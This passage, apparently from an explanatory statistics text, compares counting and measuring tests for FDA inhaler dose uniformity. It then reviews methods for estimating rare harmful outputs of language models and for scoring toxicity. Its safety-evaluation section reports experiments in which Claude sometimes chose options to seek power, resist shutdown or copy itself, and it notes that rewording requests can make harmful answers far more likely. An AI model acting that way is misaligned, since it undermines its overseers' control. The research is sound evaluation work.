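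A report can keep these advantages and still make the stronger claim, but it needs to give the sample size and the required minimum along with the Ppk. For example, "Ppk was 1.10 from 30 units, against a minimum of 1.02 for 95/99" contains all the information in a tolerance-limit test.

More fundamentally, Baudin (2023) objects that the American Society for Quality defines process capability as the inherent variability of a characteristic, but then lists indices that depend on tolerances and a particular probability model. A manufacturer can therefore raise the index by widening the specification limits, without making the product more consistent.

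The probability model matters most when people convert a high index into a failure rate. For a centred process with a Cp of 2.00, NIST's table gives two rejects per billion, but the heavy-tailed t distribution from the aircraft comparison would give about 0.06%.

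## Inhaler doses: a regulator weighs counting against measuring

Device makers can often choose between counting and measuring when they validate a process. For asthma inhalers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a counting test for the dose an inhaler delivers. An industry group countered with a tolerance-interval test, and the FDA then designed one of its own.

To measure a delivered dose, a laboratory draws air through the inhaler, fires it into a collector and analyses the drug collected. The result is a percentage of the label claim, the dose stated on the label. Collecting ten doses by hand takes about a day. Counting doses as inside or outside a range saves no laboratory work, because the laboratory has to measure each dose first.

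### Two ranges and two stages

The agency's 1998 draft guidance covers metered-dose inhalers, which spray from a pressurised canister, and dry powder inhalers. For a product that holds many doses, the laboratory takes ten inhalers from a batch and measures one dose at the beginning of each inhaler's life and one at the end. The batch passes if the 20 doses meet three conditions:

- No more than two lie outside 80–120% of the label claim.
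- None lies outside 75–125%.
- The average of the beginning doses and the average of the end doses both lie within 85–115%.

If three to six doses lie outside the inner range but the batch meets the other two conditions, the laboratory tests 20 more inhalers. No more than six of the resulting 60 doses may then lie outside 80–120%, and the other conditions still apply. A companion test with one dose per inhaler halves all these numbers.

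As with the 20 milk containers, 20 doses with none outside 75–125% support a content of only about 86% at 95% confidence.

### The cost of testing more

The industry objected mainly to the second condition, which it calls "zero tolerance". PharmTech's *Zero tolerance criteria do not assure product quality* argues for dropping it.

Suppose a batch's doses are normally distributed with a mean of 100% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About 1.2% of them lie outside 75–125%. The chance that a sample contains none of these is 78% for 20 doses, 47% for 60 and 8% for 200. A maker who tests more doses learns more about the batch but is more likely to have to reject it. In a success-run test, a longer run without failures supports a higher content. Here the maker gets no such benefit from a larger sample, so the sensible choice is to test as few doses as the agency allows.

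PharmTech's *Improving dose content uniformity testing* reports a related criticism, that the counting test requires the same amount of testing however good the batches are, so a maker of very consistent inhalers cannot use a smaller sample.

### The industry's proposal

The International Pharmaceutical Aerosol Consortium on Regulation and Science (IPAC-RS), a group of inhaler companies, submitted its alternative in November 2001. It aims at a 95/85 claim for the range 75–125%. Lan, Lin and Cao (2012), in *Evaluating Two PTI Test Procedures for Control of Delivered Dose Uniformity*, give the criteria. For a sample mean x̄ and standard deviation s, a batch passes if

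|100 − x̄| + ks ≤ 25 and s ≤ 25f/k

and if the beginning and end averages lie within 85–115%. A batch that fails at the first stage gets a second, with more doses and a smaller k.

The first criterion keeps the interval from x̄ − ks to x̄ + ks inside 75–125%. The second limits the standard deviation and matters most when the average is near 100%. In an off-target batch, nearly all the bad doses lie beyond one limit, and for 85% of doses to be within the limits, that limit has to be 1.04 standard deviations from the mean. In a centred batch, the bad doses are split between two limits, so each has to be 1.44 standard deviations away. A k suited to off-target batches would be too lenient for centred ones, and the factor f corrects for this.

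| Doses at first stage / in total | Industry k, first / second stage | Industry f | Agency k, first / second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 30 | 2.09 / 1.59 | 0.839 | 3.120 / 2.155 |
| 20 / 60 | 1.67 / 1.40 | 0.805 | 2.448 / 1.940 |
| 30 / 90 | 1.52 / 1.32 | 0.787 | 2.227 / 1.855 |

Because k falls as the sample grows, a maker who tests more doses can pass with a larger standard deviation. The agency was receptive at first. Pink Sheet's *FDA Dose Content Uniformity Standards Could Be Replaced By IPAC Proposal* quotes an agency pharmacologist who called such a test "a win/win situation for both the consumer and the industry".

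### Why the agency wanted each tail tested

In October 2005 the agency presented its own version, with narrower limits of 80% and 120% and a content of 87.5%. It divides the remaining 12.5% equally, so that no more than 6.25% of doses may lie below 80% and no more than 6.25% above 120%. The batch has to meet two one-sided tolerance limits:

x̄ − ks ≥ 80 and x̄ + ks ≤ 120

Here k is the ordinary one-sided factor for 93.75% content. The agency kept the condition on the beginning and end averages but dropped zero tolerance. It also fixed the risks of the two stages in advance, at 2.26% and 3.4%. Some samples would pass at both stages, so the combined risk is about 5%, less than the sum of the two. Fixing the risks in advance avoids the problem that arises when a reactor analyst adds runs after a bad result.

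In the transcript of FDA's *Advisory Committee for Pharmaceutical Science* (2005), Robert O'Neill, the agency's head of biostatistics for drugs, gave its reasons. He said its chemists worried separately about doses that were too high, which can harm patients, and doses that were too low, which may not work. Under the industry's standard, a batch averaging 90% could have about 14% of its doses below 75% and still have 85% between 75% and 125%, because almost none would exceed 125%.

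The agency's test therefore becomes stricter as the average moves off target. A centred batch needs 87.5% of its doses within 80–120%, but one averaging 97% needs about 92%, and one averaging 90% needs nearly 94%. The next table shows the largest sample standard deviation that can pass at the second stage, with 60 doses.

| Sample average | Industry test | Agency test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.4 | 10.3 |
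| 95% | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| 90% | 10.7 | 5.2 |
| 85% | 7.1 | 2.6 |

Michael Golden, speaking for IPAC-RS, objected to this extra strictness. By then the group was proposing a revised test with 82.5% content within 80–120%. He calculated that the agency would have to lower its content requirement from 87.5% to 70% to give similar probabilities of passing.

For centred batches, the agency's test is also stricter than its stated content implies. Novick, Christopher and colleagues (2009) found in *A Two One-Sided Parametric Tolerance Interval Test* that such batches with 87.5% content pass less than 1% of the time. A sample from one of these batches meets each limit about 5% of the time, but it must meet both to pass.

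Lan and colleagues calculated smaller k-factors that raise this figure to 5%. For 60 doses, k falls from 1.940 to 1.755. They regard this as a marked improvement, but it weakens the protection the agency wanted. A batch that averages 90% and has 6.25% of its doses below 80% can easily meet the upper limit. With the smaller factors and the 20/60 plan, such a batch would pass about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

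### How often batches pass

The next table compares the three tests for normally distributed batches, using 20 doses at the first stage and 60 in total. The industry column uses the 2001 proposal.

| Batch average | Standard deviation | Doses within 80–120% | Counting test | Agency test | Industry test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 98.8% | 96% | 99% | over 99% |
| 100% | 10 | 95.4% | 77% | 46% | over 99% |
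| 100% | 12 | 90.4% | 42% | 3% | 99% |
| 90% | 5 | 97.7% | 97% | 64% | over 99% |

For centred batches, the agency's test distinguishes low from high variability much better than the counting test. It passes the most consistent batch slightly more often and the most variable one far less often. Nozer Singpurwalla, a statistician on the advisory committee, said an ideal test would pass every batch up to some standard deviation and none beyond it. He judged the agency's test closer to that ideal than the industry's.

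The agency's test also removes the penalty for testing more doses. The batch with a standard deviation of 10 passes 19% of the time if the maker plans to test up to 30 doses, 46% with up to 60 and 69% with up to 90.

Lan and colleagues applied the same limits, 75–125%, to both tolerance-interval tests to separate the effect of the agency's method from the effect of its narrower limits. They simulated 10,000 good batches, with averages near 100% and standard deviations near 10, and 10,000 poor ones, with averages near 85% and standard deviations near 13.

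| Doses at first stage / in total | Good batches: agency test | Good batches: industry test | Poor batches: agency test | Poor batches: industry test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 30 | 52% | 87% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| 20 / 60 | 69% | 96% | 0.8% | 9.1% |
| 30 / 90 | 77% | 98% | 0.7% | 11.1% |

Even with equal limits, the agency's test rejects many more good batches than the industry's. Lan and colleagues criticize the industry's test for passing more poor batches as the sample grows. However, the simulated batches varied in quality, and some of the "poor" ones met the industry's standard. With samples of up to 90 doses, almost 95% of the "poor" batches that passed had at least 85% of their doses within the limits. Larger samples helped the test identify these batches, as they should. Whether such batches are acceptable depends on whether 85% of doses within the limits is enough, and on how much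 it matters that most of the doses outside them are low.

### A few extreme doses

The strongest argument for the counting test concerns batches whose doses are not normally distributed. Suppose 98% of doses are normally distributed around 100% of the label claim with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, but the other 2% deliver only half the claim. The counting test fails the batch if the sample contains even one half-dose, regardless of the other doses.

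A batch with one bad dose can still pass a tolerance-interval test if its other doses are good. With one half-dose among 60, the sample standard deviation is about 8.1 and the agency's lower tolerance limit is about 83%, so the batch passes. With two half-doses, the limit falls to about 78% and the batch fails. The industry's test would typically pass a batch with up to four half-doses among 60.

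Overall, this batch passes the counting test 67% of the time, the agency's test 79% of the time and the industry's 99% of the time. By the standards of the two tolerance-interval tests, the batch should pass, since 98% of the doses are close to the target. Those standards may not suit someone having an asthma attack, for whom a half-dose is much worse than a dose just outside the range. But the counting test gives that person little protection either, because it misses the fault two times out of three. The maker would need to test 149 doses to have a 95% chance of finding at least one half-dose.

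Lan and colleagues also tested milder contamination, in which 5% to 15% of doses came from a distribution shifted by 5 to 15 percentage points. Small shifts hardly changed the probability of passing. With the largest shift, the agency's test became noticeably harder to pass as the proportion of shifted doses rose, while the industry's test was less sensitive.

Measuring can detect drift in doses over an inhaler's life that counting would miss. If the beginning doses average 88% and the end doses 112%, both averages meet the 85–115% condition. But the gap alone produces a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, enough to fail the agency's test at 60 doses. The same batch would pass the counting test if every dose stayed within 80–120%.

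### The 2005 meeting

At the October 2005 meeting, Golden presented results for 77 batches of three inhalers sold in the United States. All 77 had met their approved specifications. He first reported that 26 would fail the agency's test, but he had assumed the agency would apply it separately to the beginning and end doses. After the agency corrected him, the number fell to 12: one of 23 batches of the first product, five of 28 of the second and six of 26 of the third.

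The third product was a reliever, which patients use during an attack. Paul Fackler, an industry representative on the committee, asked why the agency would reject six batches that patients had already used. Moheb Nasr, who led the agency's work on the test, replied that the companies had supplied anonymised data that his staff could not trace, and that the agency's own examples had raised no such problem. The six batches are weak evidence for either side. Golden did not know whether they had caused more adverse reactions than other batches, and a patient whose inhaler gives a low dose may take another puff.

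Singpurwalla also objected to letting the maker choose the sample size. If the doses do not follow the assumed distribution, a maker could choose a size at which poor batches tend to pass. Richard Lostritto, who helped develop the agency's test, answered that the maker must fix the size in advance and that k is stricter for smaller samples. Fixing the size in advance prevents a maker from stopping when the results look good, but neither rule resolves the objection about the distribution.

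The committee voted 8–0 to recommend that the agency revise its guidance, apply quality-by-design principles (building quality into a product during development) and keep consulting the industry. It did not choose between the two tolerance-interval tests or specify what proportion of doses the interval must cover.

### From 2005 to 2026

Companies made little use of the agency's test in the years that followed, mainly because it rejected batches that met every other published standard, but the agency remained interested in the approach. In slides, Lostritto (2012) listed tolerance-interval testing as a possible alternative to the US pharmacopoeia's test of dose uniformity and named inhalers among the cases of interest. A later research project at FDA used delivered doses as one example of setting limits with tolerance intervals.

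The agency issued a revised draft of the inhaler guidance in April 2018. *Advancing Dry Powder Inhalers*, a paper from February 2026, describes the regulatory requirement as 95% confidence that at least 90% of the units in a batch lie within 80–120% of the target dose. This 95/90 claim has a slightly higher content than the one the agency proposed in 2005, and it sets no outer range that every dose must stay within.

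A maker could support a claim in this form by either method. A success-run test would need 29 doses, all within 80–120%. A centred batch with a standard deviation of 8 would pass that test 70% of the time. If the maker computed an ordinary two-sided tolerance interval from the same 29 doses, the batch would pass about 77% of the time, provided the doses were normally distributed.

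## Rare language-model behaviours: extrapolating from measured probabilities

A laboratory has to measure an inhaler's dose before judging it good or bad, but developers of language models usually just count failures. They send the model a set of test queries, look at one answer to each, and count the answers that show some undesired behaviour. If 1,000 queries produce no such answer, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of similar queries would. A widely used model handles billions of queries a day, so a failure rate below 0.3% could still mean millions of failures daily.

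In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, proposed measuring how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, rather than counting occurrences. They then extrapolate from the riskiest test queries to a much larger number of queries.

### A probability for each query

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. The same query can therefore produce a refusal on most attempts and a harmful answer on a few. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that an answer to it shows a given behaviour. This probability lies on a continuous scale, whereas testing a single answer gives only a pass or a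 fail.

They measured the probability of a harmful answer in three ways. The first, which needs the least computation, is to choose one specific sentence that contains harmful information and multiply the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. This takes a single pass through the model and can detect probabilities far too small to find by sampling, but it misses every other wording of the same information. The second is a variant that uses the probability of one informative keyword, given the query and the start of the sentence. The third is to sample many answers and count how many contain the keyword, which is closest to the real risk but needs the most computation.

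Sampling also adds measurement error, as an imprecise balance does in an injector test. Suppose 1,000 queries all have an elicitation probability of 1%, and a researcher samples 100 answers to each. The highest measured probability would typically be 5% or 6%, just by chance. This error matters because the forecast uses only the highest values.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- the highest elicitation probability among n queries;
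- the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold;
- the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each of n queries once.

The chance of at least one harmful answer across many queries can be large even if no single query is risky. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

### A line through the ten highest scores

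The forecast starts by converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, from −2.63 for a probability of one in a million to −2.22 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for one half. The conversion spreads out tiny probabilities, and because the score has no upper limit, a line fitted to the scores never predicts a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, for high scores,

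ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. The share of queries above a given score then falls exponentially as the score rises. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three families. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the upper tail has this exponential form. The researchers' argument for the Gumbel family is an analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls predictably with more computing. They offer it as intuition, so the evidence for a straight line has to come from the data.

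They estimate a and b by least squares from the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a. (Their paper prints the sign of b the wrong way round in this formula.)

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, the tenth-highest is one in a million, and the fitted line passes through both. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have an exponent of −4 for the top 0.1% of queries and −6 for the top 1%. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds.

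| Queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures and no sign of this trend.

### From forecast to tolerance limit

The method resembles a normal-theory tolerance limit, with the query in place of the injector or steel pin, its score in place of the measured dose or strength, and the exponential tail in place of the normal distribution.

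However, the forecast has no equivalent of the k-factor, so it doesn't allow for sampling error. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that relying on ten scores makes the forecast sensitive to the test set used, and list uncertainty estimates and tests of the fit among future improvements.

The missing allowance for error in the slope would be large. If the tail is exactly exponential, we can estimate the slope from the average distance of the nine highest scores above the tenth, and easily calculate the estimate's error. If this estimate matches the slope in the example, the forecast for 100,000 queries is still 1.7%, but its 95% limits are about 0.15% and 26%.

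The upper figure is a true tolerance limit, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99.999% of queries have an elicitation probability below 26%. To make the same claim by counting, the developer would need about 300,000 queries, none of them above 26%. Measuring the probabilities cuts the sample to 1,000, a much larger reduction than the usual two-thirds. But the developer then has to trust that the assumed tail holds for queries a hundred times rarer than the test set covers.

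### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both on requests for harmful information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. Another model wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. The researchers drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and used them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

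They also looked at misaligned actions, using the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model) as the unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts. Some of the options had the model seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose such an option.

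For comparison, the researchers also fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p, which is the same as fitting a normal distribution to the scores. This fit uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole test set, as a normal-theory tolerance limit does. The table gives average absolute errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Behaviour | Quantity forecast | Error, extreme-value line | Error, log-normal fit |
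|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful information | Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information | Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information | Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions | Highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions | Share of prompts above a threshold | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The extreme-value line was better in every row, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors averaged less than 0.02 in absolute terms.

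Larger test sets improved the line's forecasts much more than those of the log-normal fit. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3, but the log-normal error fell only from 2.4 to 2.3. With more queries, the line can be fitted to scores from further into the tail, while the log-normal fit mostly describes the middle more precisely, which helps little if the tail has a different shape, as with aircraft materials. With only 100 test queries and 10,000 to forecast, the two methods did about equally well.

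The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. A method that errs equally often in both directions would be too low half the time. The line was too low in 34% of cases for harmful information and 24% for misaligned actions. The log-normal fit was too low in 72% of cases for harmful information.

Most of the harmful-information results use the probability of one fixed sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those with a relevant keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. Using the highest probability in the test set instead of extrapolating gave an error of 0.47.

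These tests extrapolate by a factor of at most 1,000, because the researchers needed to check the forecasts against real results. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they have no data at that scale.

### Kinds of query that the test set lacks

In the experiments, the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. In an independent study, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to show a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low,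 although the second set was only about eight times as large.

Two of the three causes Schwarzer and Niekum give for such errors are chance variation in the highest test scores and curvature. Chance variation tends to make the forecast too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Curvature makes the line too low if the tail thins out more slowly than an exponential curve, and too high if it thins out faster, as a normal tail does.

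The third cause is a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. Suppose one query in 5,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test set of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of these, in which case its ten highest scores carry no information about the trick. About 20 of the next 100,000 queries would use it. As with the jammed autoinjector, better curve fitting cannot solve this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model until its tail is easier to predict. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60.

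People trying to misuse a model make the problem worse, because they change their queries when they find something that works. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, but they suggest using real queries from earlier deployments as the test set and updating the forecast while the model is in use.

### Estimating one query's probability with fewer samples

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute when harmful answers are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show that checking one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% had produced at least one.

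To estimate the probability with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. They alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, draw k answers from the altered model, and correct for the alteration:

estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if a separate judge model labels answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and altered models produce that answer. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then about 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to measure that probability even roughly. A sample of 500 would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

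The estimate is unbiased, but its precision depends on how much the ratio p/q varies among harmful answers. If the ratio were the same for every harmful answer and the altered model gave only harmful answers, a single answer would give the exact probability. To reduce the variation, Angell and colleagues keep the altered model close to the original. They blend the two models' token probabilities and can switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

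With 1,000 answers per request, most estimates agreed with counts from 10,000 answers. The researchers report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling. For example, it can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method was also at least as accurate as plain sampling for two milder faults, flattering the user and inventing facts.

Comparing the estimates with direct counts is least reliable for the rarest behaviours, where the method would be most useful. A behaviour with a true probability of one in 10,000 will be absent from 37% of samples of 10,000 answers. Angell and colleagues left requests with a count of zero out of the comparison. They also report estimates below one in a million, which are too low to confirm or refute with 10,000 answers.

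An unbiased estimate can still be too low nearly every time. Suppose that half of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the altered model produces only once in 10,000 attempts. A sample of 500 misses that kind 95% of the time, and the estimate is then about half the true value. In most of the remaining samples, one such answer appears, and its large ratio raises the estimate to about ten times the true value. The average over many samples is correct, but an evaluator who draws only one sample of 500 will probably get the low figure and not notice the error.

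Angell and colleagues also found that the wording of a request greatly affects the estimated probability of a harmful answer. They had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request about prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about one in eight million to 28%. An estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model responds to other wordings of the same request.

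The researchers then used 30% of the rewritten requests (the test set) to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This method assumes no tail shape, so it cannot predict a probability above the highest one in the test set. The test was also easier than it sounds, because if they assigned each rewrite at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request in the other 70% had a rewording in the test set. Like aircraft specimens from one batch, reworded requests provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated ones.

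### Clopper–Pearson intervals and a proven lower bound

None of these estimates comes with a confidence statement. For counted failures, the Clopper–Pearson interval provides one, and it is valid for any sample size. Suppose x of n answers are harmful. The upper end of a 95% interval is the probability at which x or fewer harmful answers would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the probability at which x or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Ten harmful answers out of 10,000 give an interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. (Angell and colleagues use this example, but they print the upper end as 0.018%, which is below the estimate itself.)

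If none of the n answers is harmful, the interval runs from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). A success-run test uses the one-sided version, which has 0.05 in place of 0.025. It therefore needs 59 results without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5%, while the two-sided interval needs 72.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, object that the lower end stays at zero until a harmful answer appears, which may take a very large sample. They also want a bound that is certain, with no 5% risk of error. Their method treats all possible answers to one query as a tree that branches at each token:

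1. Start from the empty answer and extend the most promising partial answer by one token. The choice depends on the partial answer's probability and on whether the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful text.
2. Have a checker label each new partial answer as harmful or harmless.
3. If it is harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it. If not, keep it for later.
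4. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

The running total cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, because it adds up the probabilities of separate harmful outcomes and omits any that the search has not found. A poor search gives a smaller total, but that total is still a valid lower bound. The proof assumes that an answer remains harmful once any part of it is harmful, and that the checker's labels are correct. In most of the experiments, the checker was a list of forbidden words.

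The guarantee comes at a high price. The table shows three of Nazeri and colleagues' results, each with a budget of about 1,000 tokens.

| Subject of the query | Harmful share of sampled answers | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explosive | 0% | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Robbery | 8.6% | 2.4% to 21% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Hacking | 10% | 2.7% to 24% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

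For the query about an explosive, sampling found no harmful answers, but the search proved that the model can give one. For the other two queries, a few dozen sampled answers gave lower limits of over 2% on the probability of a harmful answer, millions of times higher than the bounds proved by the search. The probability of a long answer is the product of many token probabilities, so any particular long answer is extremely unlikely, and the few harmful answers that a search finds account for almost none of the total probability of a harmful answer.

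A lower bound also cannot show that a model is safe. A bound of 10⁻¹⁶ is consistent with a failure rate of 10%, as with the query about hacking. A claim that at least 95% of answers are acceptable requires an upper limit on the failure rate. In principle, the same search could provide one by adding up the probabilities of answers it had confirmed as harmless, but it would have to cover nearly all of the model's possible answers. Counting failures in sampled answers remains the practical way to get an upper limit. Showing with 95% confidence that one query's failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers with no failures.

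An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of error can use importance sampling to raise the lower limit considerably. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased, nonnegative estimate exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a 95% lower limit, provided the evaluator chose the altered model before drawing the sample. For example, an estimate of one in 10,000 gives a lower limit of one in 200,000. No similar rule gives an upper limit, because the altered model's samples may omit a whole kind of harmful answer.

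### Access to the model

The methods also require different kinds of access to the model, which matters because outside evaluators often see only its answers.

| Method | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Forecast for many queries, no confidence level | Token probabilities, or answers alone if the evaluator samples repeatedly |
| Angell and colleagues | Unbiased estimate for one query | The model's weights, to alter its activations |
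| Nazeri and colleagues | Certain lower bound for one query | Token probabilities and internal activations |
| Clopper–Pearson interval | Lower and upper limits with a stated confidence | Answers alone |

Newer methods need less access to the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift their sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to turn harmful. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that treats the model as a black box and estimates how often prompts from a defined distribution cause a behaviour.

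*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests forecasting from direct estimates by using them as the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues extrapolate. This would reduce the measurement error in the ten highest scores and avoid relying on one fixed sentence. The forecast would still depend on the tail continuing in a straight line and on the test set containing every kind of query that matters.

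## Toxicity and harm scores: does the number stand for the outcome?

Forecasts of rare behaviours depend on deciding which answers are harmful. Evaluators often leave this to another program, which gives each answer a toxicity or harm score. The program may be a classifier trained on examples people have labelled, or a "judge", a language model that grades answers by written instructions.

A toxicity score is a surrogate score, a number measured in place of the outcome of interest. A score above 0.5 is therefore only evidence of a failure, whereas an injector dose outside its limits is itself a failure, because the requirement is a volume in millilitres. A tolerance limit computed from toxicity scores bounds only the scores.

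A bound on the score supports a claim about harm only under four conditions:

- More harmful outputs get higher scores.
- The threshold corresponds to a known level or probability of harm.
- The scores are accurate in the upper tail, where most failures should be.
- A given score means the same thing when the tested model changes.

A good weighing balance meets the equivalent conditions for any injector, because a gram is the same amount whichever factory made the injector. For toxicity and harm scores, researchers have to check each condition against human judgements.

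### Certainty and severity

A widely used toxicity score comes from Perspective API, a commercial tool trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced a standard set of prompts for testing language models, explains that the tool's developers calibrated the score so that users can read it as the probability that a comment is toxic. About 70% of comments with a score of 0.7 should be toxic. The benchmark counts a text as toxic if its score is above 0.5.

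Perspective defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that a higher score means the classifier is more certain that a text is toxic, not that the text is worse. A crude insult can score close to 1 because nearly everyone would call it toxic, while polite instructions for poisoning someone may score close to 0. Users still sometimes treat the score as a scale of severity, and *SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) describes it that way.

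Classifiers also differ in what they score as harmful. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) lists texts on which two classifiers disagreed most. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gave 0.93 to a text recommending sellers of marijuana seeds, and Perspective gave it 0.08. Both scores may be reasonable, since the text is polite but promotes a drug. A tolerance limit of 0.1 on one score would not provide a bound on the other.

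### An average over 99,442 prompts

*CELEUS* (2026) presents a way to estimate a model's average score from fewer evaluations. In one experiment, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available language model, on 99,442 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. A classifier called ToxicBERT scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the average over all the prompts was 0.047.

The method first has a smaller model, here Qwen2.5-7B, answer every prompt, and uses its scores as predictions for the larger model. It then picks prompts one at a time, favouring those with a predicted score near 0.5, where the prediction is least certain. After each pick, it scores the larger model's answer and calculates

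estimate = (known scores + predicted scores for the rest)/N + (actual − predicted)/(Nq)

Here N is the number of prompts, q is the probability of picking that prompt, and the known scores are those from earlier rounds. Suppose there are 100,000 prompts, the predictions average 0.04, and the first pick was twice as likely to be picked as an average prompt, so Nq is 2. If its predicted score is 0.5 and its actual score is 0.9, the estimate is 0.04 + (0.9 − 0.5)/2, or 0.24. Single estimates vary widely, but dividing by q makes them correct on average, however poor the predictions are.

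The method turns these estimates into a confidence interval by placing an imaginary bet against every possible value of the average. Each bet starts with a stake of 1 and grows when the estimates contradict that value. If the value is correct, its bet has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40. The interval contains the values whose bets have stayed below 40. A small extra allowance, with its own 2.5% risk, covers the difference between these prompts and the wider population they came from.

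The evaluator can therefore check the interval after every answer and stop when it is narrow enough. This is not valid with ordinary intervals, for the same reason that a reactor analyst cannot keep adding runs after a bad result. In a simulation, intervals from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed the true value 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%, while those from CELEUS missed it 2% of the time.

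In the toxicity experiment, CELEUS needed a median of 529 evaluations to reach an interval 0.05 wide. A standard betting method that picked prompts at random and used no predictions needed about 745, so CELEUS used 29% fewer. The researchers chose one setting after trying five on the same prompts, and they acknowledge that this may favour their method.

The method did not reduce the total work in this evaluation. It saved about 216 answers from the larger model, but the smaller model had to answer all 99,442 prompts and ToxicBERT had to score those answers. The method makes sense when each evaluation takes a lot of work, for example when an expert has to read the answer. An evaluator willing to fix the sample size in advance could also use a conventional approximate interval. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.047 have a standard deviation of at most 0.21, so about 275 randomly chosen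 prompts would give an interval of the same width.

### What the average leaves open

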